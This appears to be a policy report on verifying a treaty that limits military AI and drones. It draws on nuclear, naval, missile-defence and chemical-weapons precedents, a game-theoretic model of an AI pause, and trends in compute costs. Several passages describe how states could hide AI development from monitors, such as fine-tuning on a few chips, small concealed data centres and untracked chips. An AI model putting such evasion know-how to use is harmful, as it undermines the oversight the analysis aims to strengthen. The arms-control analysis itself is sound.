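The IAEA has long compared detection time with conversion time, which is how long a country would take to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Under an IAEA rule quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time "should correspond approximately" to conversion time. The table combines conversion times from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary with target detection times from the 2001 edition. These targets determine how often inspectors visit.

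| Material | Conversion time | Target detection time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% U-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency may accept longer detection times in a country where it has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

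The conversion times are deliberately short. They assume the country already has the necessary plants, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested every other part of the bomb. They leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. A similarly cautious estimate for drones would count only the steps that remain after a party has done everything the treaty allows, such as collecting images and stockpiling aircraft.

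The IAEA's targets do not guarantee a warning. If a country removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. The targets also include no time for a response. The agency presumably accepts this because inspecting every site each week would be expensive and intrusive.

Inspectors may also miss a violation when they visit. When deciding how many items to measure, they aim for a 90% chance of detecting missing material where they want a high probability of detection, and a 20% chance where a low probability is enough. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm to 5% or less.

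### What monitors could see

Large training runs would be the easiest step towards military AI for monitors to detect. Thousands of chips compute together, exchange results and start again about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter outside the operator's control. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They have not yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre.

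The same meter would probably miss fine-tuning. The simulated data centre always had four fine-tuning jobs running alongside its main work, and the method treated them as normal background. Park and colleagues needed only two or three chips to adapt a model to military doctrine, so their work would hardly have shown up in the power use of a large commercial site. A party that used a general model without further training would leave no training trace.

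Production is easier to see because a drone factory needs workers, parts and deliveries. If inspectors visited a known factory every three months, they would discover illegal production within three months of its start. In the 10-month example, that would leave about seven months to respond.

Exercises are also fairly visible, but they happen late. In the 18-week example, units train with the drones only in the last four weeks. If monitors first noticed the programme then, governments would have at most four weeks to respond. If they noticed engineers testing the drones outdoors in week 10, governments would have eight.

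Monitors would see much less of the other two domains. A party with a strong model could prepare for network attacks in two to eight weeks, working indoors on a few computers, and other governments might learn of it only when the attacks began. A planning tool might look like ordinary office software until a headquarters used it in an exercise. People inside the programme might be the best source of evidence for both. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking claims about AI models and how developers work. But nobody can predict when a whistleblower will come forward, so a treaty that relied on them would have a very uncertain detection time.

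Detecting an activity also does not show what it is for. Daley, drawing on the researchers Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, compares a missile silo, which is large, fixed and has an obvious purpose, with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A drone factory is somewhere in between, because it is easy to find but may be supplying either surveyors or an army.

Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons. The treaty banning those weapons still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They attribute the lack of one to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the peaceful uses of most of the research. These obstacles also apply to AI, and software is also intangible and changes quickly.

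### The covert route

The discussion so far has assumed that monitors know where to look, but on the covert route a party works outside declared and monitored facilities. The IAEA faced this problem in the 1990s, when it discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities in some countries whose declared sites it was inspecting. Its members responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gave inspectors wider powers.

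The agency now studies whole "acquisition paths", which can combine declared and secret steps. In one of its examples, a country takes spent fuel from its declared stock, extracts the plutonium without permission at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a secret site. A party to a drone treaty could similarly download a permitted model, fine-tune it in secret and buy civilian drones openly.

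Larger secret computing sites are easier for monitors to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside. If a country made an effort to hide its chips, outsiders could not rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

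Monitors could combine satellite images with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting suspect sites, checking the records of companies that supply data centres, and searching news reports and social media for signs of construction. Monitors using these methods would struggle to find a well-guarded underwater site, or training spread over many small sites.

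Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards instead of hoping to find secret data centres. But tracking would do little to stop a party from hiding the few chips it needs for fine-tuning. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world may have no known owner. The strictest proposal they compare would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which is probably still more computing power than the South Korean team used.

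Secrecy also slows the violator, which may have to train units in small groups, buy parts through front companies and avoid outdoor tests. But it can delay detection even more. Suppose secrecy lengthened the 18-week drone programme to 30 weeks but postponed detection from week 8 to week 26. If governments needed six weeks to respond, the warning margin would fall from four weeks to minus two. Analysts should therefore calculate the margin for every plausible route, because the fastest may not be the most dangerous.

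### Gan's model of a pause

These examples use a fixed detection time, but monitors might find a violation early, late or never. Gan's November 2026 model of a frontier AI pause treats detection as a matter of chance.

The follower needs 12 months to catch up in secret with the paused leader, and the leader has to discover this and restart its own programme before then. Gan calls the time available for discovery the window, w. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus the leader's restart time. In the main example, the restart time is zero.

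The variable m is the rate at which monitoring produces proof of a violation, in findings per month. At m = 0.03, a violator has roughly a 3% chance of discovery each month. The probability of discovery within the window is:

P = 1 − e^(−mw)

Whether that probability deters the follower depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives each outcome a value. The follower gets 2.5 if both countries comply, 3.2 if its breakout goes unanswered, and 1.0 if the leader discovers the breakout and both countries race. Complying is at least as attractive as cheating if:

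2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives mw ≥ 0.383, so the monitoring required is:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

The required monitoring is therefore inversely proportional to the window. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, but monitoring at a rate of m findings a month reduces that gain by 27 × m, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, the monitoring needed would outweigh the gain from cooperating.

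As computing power grows, the window shrinks even if both countries comply, and the required monitoring rises.

| Months into the pause | Window (months) | Findings needed per month | Below the ceiling of 0.056? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart. A fixed rule, such as discovering any violation within a year, would fail even sooner. A follower that began cheating in month 12 would catch up in 8.6 months, so discovering the violation after ten months would satisfy the rule but be too late.

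The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The dates depend heavily on such choices. The agreement would remain worthwhile until at least month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but would never be worthwhile if it cost twice as much. Gan also tests the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind the model. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower cheat during the first six months than start a race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

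Deterring a violation is also easier than stopping one. At the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring gives only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time, so a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries would pay for.

### Applying the formula to drones

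Gan does not apply the model to narrow military AI. The extension to drones here uses the two illustrative drone estimates as windows and keeps Gan's payoffs and costs.

Under the 18-week estimate (about 4.1 months), the treaty needs 0.383/4.1, or about 0.09 findings a month. That is well above the ceiling of 0.056, so the treaty fails. Under the 10-month estimate, it needs 0.038 findings a month and passes.

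The longer estimate passes only if governments can respond within about three months, because a slower response would leave a window of less than 6.89 months. It also fails if the party has a faster route, such as buying civilian drones, which would cut the time to 22 weeks (about five months) and raise the required monitoring to 0.076. Inspectors who watched the factories but not the civilian drone market could therefore mistake a failing treaty for a passing one.

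The payoffs are the weakest part of this extension. A drone treaty probably matters less to each country than a pause on frontier AI. If every payoff were half as large and monitoring cost the same, the required monitoring would not change, but the ceiling would fall to 0.028 and the 10-month estimate would also fail. Cheaper monitoring could offset this, and counting drones may well be cheaper than auditing every large data centre.

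The formula also assumes that evidence is equally likely to appear in any month. A drone programme probably produces most of its evidence near the end, when units start training, and by then governments may not have time to respond.

### A target of two to three years

The September 2026 proposal for an AI pause modelled on the Iran deal calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. The breakout period ends when AI can either improve itself without human help or help people carry out biological attacks.

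The author wants to be confident that the true breakout time is at least one year, so that slow-moving institutions have time to react, and notes that many organisations hold top-level meetings only once a year. The extra one or two years in the target allow for error, because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, as each advance can speed up the next. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months.

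The proposal acknowledges that any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and meeting this one would require sacrifices. The author thought AI was only one or two years away from improving itself, so meeting the target could mean destroying the weights of the most capable models.

Two years would be longer than any of the illustrative totals for narrow military AI, so a treaty with that target would probably have to ban much of what it was meant to permit. The reasons for such a long target also apply more to some capabilities than to others. Better models could quickly shorten the time needed to prepare a network attack, but they would not greatly speed up a factory that builds 1,000 drones a month.

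The allowance for error is more widely useful than the number of years. If inspectors visit every 13 weeks and governments need 12 weeks to respond, the true breakout time must exceed 25 weeks. If analysts think the true time could be as little as half their estimate, they should require an estimate of more than 50 weeks.

### What closer monitoring reveals

Negotiators could accept a shorter breakout time if monitors could detect violations faster, but closer monitoring also exposes secrets. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the exposure of secrets.

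Daley examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask about chips, network traffic and the training itself. They could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites are used for national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

Better technology may not solve this. Satellites and automated analysis can reduce the need for inspectors on site, but they can also extract more information from the same data. A rival might infer from a series of routine reports how often a laboratory runs experiments, and could store the reports to analyse later with stronger AI.

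The problem is probably worse for military AI, because the systems under inspection are themselves military secrets. An inspector who checked whether a drone had banned targeting software could learn how the drone finds its targets, and therefore how to deceive it. If such risks doubled the effective cost of monitoring in Gan's example, the critical window would rise to 13.8 months, so even a 10-month breakout time would be too short.

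Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond whether a party is complying, and to let that party check what the monitors collected. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

Some uncertainty would remain, and Daley argues that how much to accept is a political judgement. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The negotiations failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

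Opponents of a treaty can also exploit real uncertainty. A country can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a complete test ban stressed that a country might hide tests this way, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Daley expects similar arguments about AI. A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating in Gan's model, but a legislature might reject a treaty if about two out of three attempted violations would go undetected.

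Daley warns that these problems can worsen each other. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

Joint testing might slow this cycle. For two decades, an international Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system for the comprehensive test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long process, and suggests short rounds of tests that could begin unofficially, before governments settle their negotiating positions.

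## Choosing limits that lengthen the breakout time

If a treaty leaves too little time for detection and response, negotiators can lengthen the breakout time by changing what the parties may keep. Governments have written limits on latent capacity into treaties since at least 1922, with mixed results.

### Merchant ships and the Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Article XIV, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), also barred them from preparing merchant ships in peacetime for weapons that would turn them into warships, except by strengthening the decks to carry guns of up to 6 inches.

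Article XIV covered merchant ships, which left a gap for naval tenders. Japan used this gap in 1934, when it began building the Chitose, a seaplane tender designed for fairly easy conversion into an aircraft carrier. It converted the ship between January 1943 and January 1944. The Chitose and its sister ship displaced about 11,200 tons each, together more than a quarter of the 81,000 tons of carriers the treaty had allowed Japan.

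Japan also prepared civilian ships for conversion. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the navy paid 60% of the cost of two fast liners that later became the carriers Hiyo and Junyo. The liners had double hulls, extra compartments, and more room for fuel and cables than a liner needed. The site describes this as a way around the treaty limits, but it also dates the start of construction to early 1939, after the treaty had expired. The liners are therefore better evidence that shipbuilders can hide military preparations in a civilian design than that Japan violated the treaty.

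Outsiders found the results hard to follow. The US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Japanese Aircraft Carriers* (August 1943) mentioned reports of converted tenders, passenger ships, cargo hulls and oilers, but had only provisional silhouettes of the new escort carriers.

### Radars and the ABM Treaty

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) limited American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each country could defend two areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptor missiles at the launch sites in each. The negotiators also wanted to prevent either side from preparing a nationwide defence that it could finish quickly, so Article I banned even "a base for such a defense".

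Several other articles supported this ban. Article V prohibited systems for reloading launchers rapidly, which would have helped a party fire interceptors it had stored elsewhere. Article VI prohibited giving other missiles and radars a missile-defence capability, or testing them in that role. It also required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, which made them of little use for defending the interior.

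The parties also agreed a numerical limit on phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The State Department (1972) explained that the limit used a radar's "potential":

potential = average power emitted (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

Outside a few permitted uses, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential (emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres) above three million. The limit applied even to air traffic control radars, because a sufficiently powerful one could also help guide interceptors. It did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space.

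Radars were a good thing to limit because they took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. A new radar could therefore be the first sign of an illegal network.

In July 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, analysts believed that the Soviet Union had been building it for several years and would have it working in 1987. The United States therefore had about four years' warning, even though its satellites had missed the start of construction.

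Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. In an internal note, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) conceded that it violated Article VI because its antenna faced inwards. The Soviet Union probably broke the treaty to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) recounts that a legal site near Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure. It also recounts that the Soviet foreign minister later told his American counterpart that the radar was for early warning. American hardliners had taken the radar as evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to fight a nuclear war.

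The American response was much slower than the detection. In July 1988 the national security adviser, Powell, sent President Reagan a staff paper on whether to declare a "material breach", which would have allowed the United States to suspend parts of the treaty (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). Most advisers thought there were grounds, because the partly built radar had already shortened the warning time, but no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped work on the radar before it was finished, admitted the violation in October 1989 and began taking the radar down in May 1990, almost seven years after its discovery (*Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, Los Angeles Times, 1990).

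### Converted plants and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required countries to destroy the plants that had made their chemical weapons or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use. A converted plant must be no easier to convert to weapons production than an ordinary peaceful plant that does not handle the most dangerous chemicals. *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), gives the detailed conditions. The owner must destroy all specialised equipment and remove the features that distinguish the buildings from ordinary ones. Inspectors may enter at any time for the next ten years.

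Some countries temporarily used former weapons plants to destroy their chemical weapons. The convention requires that restarting weapons production at these plants take at least as long as it would at a plant that is closed and under maintenance. This is very close to a limit on breakout time, although the minimum is set by comparison with a closed plant rather than as a number of weeks.

The rules on plants seem to have worked well. The United Nations reports that 14 countries declared 97 plants and that all had been destroyed or converted by the end of 2018. Owners destroyed 74 and converted 23, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention. But the rules only remove the head start that a former weapons plant would give. A country with a large chemical industry still has the latent capacity of its ordinary plants.

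### Limiting the slow, visible step

Negotiators gain the most by limiting a step that is slow, visible to others, and hard to avoid. Building large radars met all three conditions. The limit on Japan's carriers failed the third, because the navy could build a carrier from a tender instead of a merchant ship.

A limit also works better if inspectors can check it without knowing a party's intentions. Satellites could show where a radar was and which way it faced, and experts could estimate its power. But nobody could see whether the radar was meant for tracking satellites or guiding interceptors, so the exception for space tracking gave the Soviet Union a cover story.

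For military AI, the limit must also apply to a step on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the total time. Several inputs are possible candidates:

| Limit on | Step it lengthens | How inspectors could check it | Main cost to civilian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Building or improving a strong model | Track chips from the factory and visit data centres | Less computing power for all kinds of AI |
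| Access to the strongest models | Obtaining a model | Audit who can use or copy the weights | Loss of the best tools, including for defending networks |
| Training data, by filtering | Adapting the model | Examine the data and test the model | Small for specialised material, large for hacking |
| Military data sets | Collecting and labelling data | Audit declared archives | Small |
| Weapon interfaces | Integration | Take apart a sample of drones | Fewer interchangeable parts |
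| Stocks of platforms | Production | Count drones in depots, factories and orders | Small, unless the limit includes civilian drones |
| Exercises | Unit training | Use satellites and send observers | Very small |
| Research | Any step that still needs a new method | Interview staff and visit laboratories | Restrictions on universities and companies |

### Chips and models

A country with 10,000 drones in stock needs 18 weeks to equip them with target recognition. A limit on chips would probably not lengthen that time, because adapting the model is not on the critical path. The South Korean team that adapted a model to military doctrine used 166 chip-hours, which one chip could in principle supply in a week. A limit low enough to delay such a project would have to cover individual chips, so it would also affect universities and small companies.

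Chips matter more if a party has to train its own strong model. They also determine how many hacking agents it can run at once.

In the worked example, restricting access to the strongest models would add 17 to 30 weeks to the breakout time for network attack, because a party without such a model would have to wait that long for an open-weight one. This is probably the largest gain available in that domain, but it would last only until someone released a good enough open-weight model.

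The restriction would also be difficult to apply to a country with its own leading AI company. That country would have to delete the weights, and inspectors would struggle to verify that it had. Civilian customers could lose less if the company kept the weights on secure servers and let them use the model remotely. That would stop foreign armed forces from modifying it, but the company's own government could still demand a copy.

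### Data

Filtering military material out of a model's training data would lengthen adaptation, though a party could undo some of the effect by later supplying the missing documents or images. If filtering lengthened adaptation in the drone example from 3 weeks to 12, the total breakout time would rise from 18 weeks to 22.

A limit on military data sets would have a more direct effect. In the drone example, a ban on storing suitable footage would stop a country from saving five weeks. For planning, if a treaty kept parties from preparing data in advance and this raised the shortest time for data preparation from six weeks to 12, the shortest total would rise from 14 weeks to 20.

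A party could hide an archive of footage on a few drives. Transfers between countries may be easier to control, since more people know about them. The ABM Treaty banned transfers of missile-defence systems, and the State Department noted that the ban included blueprints prepared specially for building them. A similar rule could stop countries from sharing labelled battlefield footage, but it would not affect a country that had collected its own. Ukraine, which is now opening its footage to British companies, would also have good reason to refuse such a rule.

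### Interfaces, platforms and exercises

A weapon interface connects AI software to a weapon's cameras, radio and controls. A treaty could ban ready-made connections for targeting software on permitted drones, much as Article XIV banned preparing merchant ships for guns.

This limit would lengthen the critical path immediately. If integration took ten weeks instead of six, the total breakout time for drones would rise from 18 weeks to 22. Restrictions on physical parts, such as mountings and arming circuits, would probably last longer than software locks, which a party could remove with an update. Farmers and surveyors might object because they also benefit from drones that accept different equipment.

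Drawing on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty on military AI could require that a permitted military drone take at least as long to convert as an ordinary civilian one. Inspectors could test this by giving engineers one of each and timing the work.

A limit on the number of drones in stock lengthens the breakout time only if building the remaining drones would take longer than the other work. At 1,000 a month, a factory can build about 4,150 drones during the 18 weeks that the other work takes, so a country that needs 10,000 could start with about 5,850 and lose no time. A cap of 8,000 would therefore have no effect, but a cap of 4,000 would raise the breakout time to six months and a complete ban would raise it to ten.

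The effect also depends on how fast the country can build. At Ukraine's present rate, a country could build all 10,000 before its engineers had finished collecting data, so a stock limit would add no time unless the treaty also limited the factories.

A ban on exercises with the prohibited system would add less time. Without the ban, a country whose units had already practised with the system could skip the last four weeks and finish in 14 weeks. Under the ban, an exercise would also be evidence of a violation in itself, as testing an air-defence radar for missile defence was under the ABM Treaty. For network attack, the ban would add a week or two at most, and a party could easily hide the exercise.

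### Research

Research is the hardest of these to limit. The ABM Treaty prohibited the development and testing of mobile and space-based systems but did not mention research.

Some proposals for a new Iran deal go much further. The Washington Institute's *A “Good Deal” with Iran?*, by the former Mossad intelligence director Zohar Palti, calls for a ban of at least fifty years on enrichment research, including simulations. The ban would cover universities, and inspectors would monitor scientists as well as sites. Palti would also ban work that combines missile and nuclear technology. He says these terms would be sufficient to prevent a breakout, but does not claim that Iran would accept them.

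A similar ban for military AI would be hard to define, because the same computer vision research helps drones find tanks and cars avoid pedestrians. The worked examples use methods that engineers already have, so a research ban would not lengthen the breakout time in any of them. It might keep those times from getting shorter, which could matter more for network attack than for drone production.

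### Why limits have to be set together

A party can often make up for a limit on one input by using more of another. The Iran deal restricted centrifuges, enrichment levels and stockpiles together for this reason. The September 2026 proposal for an AI pause suggests that a treaty permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might leave about the same breakout time as one permitting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

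Gan's assumption that research goes twice as fast with four times the computing power makes it possible to calculate such trade-offs. Breakout time is then proportional to:

remaining work / √(number of chips)

If a weaker model left about 41% more work, the party could offset this by doubling its chips, because √2 is about 1.41. If the model left twice as much work, the party would need four times as many chips.

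Under the same formula, a limit on chips alone has to be severe. To double the breakout time, a treaty would have to take away three-quarters of a party's chips. With centrifuges and a given feed, taking away half would be enough. Gan's assumption concerns frontier research and may not hold for adapting a model to a military task.

Using more chips to run a weaker model can also compensate for its weakness. In AISI's hacking tests, the best models completed much longer tasks when they could use more tokens. If a treaty limited the strength of models but not the computing power available to run them, a party could still get close to the end point in network attack. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how long a country would need to reach a given model capability from different starting points, so negotiators do not yet have a reliable way to weigh limits on models against limits on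 chips.

Parties can substitute one source of drone equipment for another. The table uses the same target of 10,000 drones, with six weeks to buy civilian drones and ten weeks to fit the software to them.

| Limits in force | Fastest route left | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stored drones and stored footage | 13 weeks |
| No stored footage | Stored drones, new footage | 18 weeks |
| No stored drones | Civilian drones, stored footage | 20 weeks |
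| No stored footage or drones | Civilian drones, new footage | 22 weeks |
| No stored drones, and no way to use civilian ones | Newly built drones | About 43 weeks |

The ban on stored footage alone adds five weeks to the breakout time, and the ban on stored drones alone adds seven, but together they add only nine. If other governments need 10 weeks to detect a breakout and 12 to respond, there is no warning margin even with both bans.

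Closing the civilian route adds far more time, but no government is likely to ban surveying drones. A treaty could instead let owners keep their drones but require sealed controls, so that fitting new software took longer. If this raised integration from 10 weeks to 20, the civilian route would take 8 + 20 + 4 = 32 weeks for a country that also had to collect footage, and the warning margin would be 10 weeks.

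A strong limit can also make a weaker one unnecessary. If the country has to build its drones, production takes about 43 weeks whether or not it has stored footage. Negotiators who could close the civilian route completely could therefore drop the ban on stored footage, which inspectors would struggle to check.

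## Keeping the estimate current

A breakout estimate depends on what a party has and knows on one date. Both can change quickly, so a sound estimate may be badly wrong a few years later even if the treaty's limits stay the same.

### Iran after 2018

The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran installed more than a thousand advanced centrifuges, which enriched uranium three to five times as fast as its old ones, and began enriching to 60%. According to *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?* (Levite, 2021), Iran's breakout time had fallen to about three months by February 2021 and was still shrinking. Levite, a former senior official at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, thought diplomacy was much less likely to succeed in three months than in a year.

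Levite also argued that a return to the 2015 limits would not restore the one-year breakout time, because Iran would keep the experience and industry it had built up since. By June 2025, Iran's best centrifuges were roughly six times as efficient as those of 2015 and it could install them faster, according to *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs.

That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes killed nuclear scientists and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. A second war began in February 2026 but barely affected the nuclear programme. Neither campaign could remove what Iranian engineers had learned about making and running centrifuges.

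### Sharp's recalculation

In 2026 American and Iranian negotiators discussed a "zero-zero" deal, under which Iran would stop enriching for a time and give up all its enriched uranium. In *Coming Up Short*, Sharp uses the same simple model as for the 2015 deal to test a stricter version, in which Iran would also have no centrifuges.

Under the new assumptions, Iran installs six cascades a month (close to its actual rate in 2025) instead of two, and each machine produces about six SWU a year instead of one. Each month of installation therefore adds about 6,120 SWU a year of capacity, 18 times as much as before.

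| Iran's starting position | Capacity added each month (SWU a year) | Months to accumulate 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 limits, 2015 technology | 340 | 7 | About a year |
| 2015 limits, present technology | 6,120 | Just over 3 | 4 to 5 months |
| No centrifuges or enriched uranium | 6,120 | About 5 | 6 to 7 months |

The strictest possible limits on centrifuges and uranium would thus provide only about half as much warning as the 2015 deal. A limit of zero centrifuges cannot be tightened, so Sharp suggests gaining time in other ways, such as destroying any centrifuges in storage and inspecting centrifuge factories.

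The recalculation assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges ready to install, which Sharp acknowledges may be wrong. Iran may have been using up a stockpile of centrifuges in 2025, and the bombing damaged its centrifuge factories. If Iran could install only two of the new cascades a month, by the same arithmetic it would need about eight months instead of about five to accumulate the 1,000 kg from zero, before the final enrichment to 90%.

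### An estimate without an inventory

Inspectors cannot currently settle such questions. Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since June 2025, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Since then they have inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but the agency has been unable to verify it for well over a year. Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack.

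Inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

These gaps greatly change the estimate. Turning 60% uranium into 25 kg of weapons-grade material with 20% tails takes about 56 SWU under the separative work formula, compared with about 1,000 SWU starting from 3.67%. If the 60% stock survived and Iran had one working cascade of 170 modern centrifuges, it could do the 56 SWU of work in about 20 days. If Iran has lost all its enriched uranium and centrifuges, it would need at least the six to seven months that Sharp calculates, and probably longer if its factories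 are also disabled.

An analyst can therefore get almost any breakout time between three weeks and most of a year, depending on how much of the programme they assume survived. The formulas are as good as they were in 2015, but the result is a guess because analysts have to guess the inventory.

### How quickly AI estimates age

An estimate for military AI would have the same weakness if inspectors lost access to a party's models or drone depots. It could also go out of date faster, even with full access, because AI capabilities quickly become cheaper and more widely available.

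In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when a capability is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. A treaty limit on a new capability may therefore need revision soonest.

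These figures measure the price of running a model. For a limit on training, analysts need to know how quickly the computation required for a given capability falls. Estimates vary widely. A study of models from 2012 to 2023 found a threefold fall each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds an annual fall of 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. It forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

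Open-weight models also keep improving. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best one on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship models were two to six months behind when they came out. The lag may be longer than such comparisons suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

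Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open models are already useful to attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, an open model, turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

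An estimate of breakout time goes out of date even if the lag between closed and open-weight models stays constant. Suppose closed models first reach the end point for network attack in January. A party without such a model would then need 19 to 38 weeks, mostly to wait for an open-weight equivalent. By August the equivalent would probably be available, and the same party would need only two to eight weeks.

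### The enforcement breaking point

Monitoring becomes harder as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Koopmanschap and Barten define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the computing threshold at which the policy stops being effective. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing prohibited work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones.

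They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Monitors could probably still control the chips they know about, since they would check each one. Monitors could also track new chips, because only a few companies can make advanced ones. But costs would rise as more parties became able to break the agreement.

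Suppose that training a model for network attack takes 100,000 H100s, and a treaty requires every site of that size to accept monitoring. If the number of chips needed falls by a factor of r each year, then:

chips needed after t years = 100,000 / rᵗ

The time until the requirement falls to a given number of chips is:

t = ln(100,000 / number of chips) / ln r

The table applies this to three rates. The middle one is Epoch AI's figure for running costs, used here as a stand-in for training.

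| Yearly fall in chips needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months | 32 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

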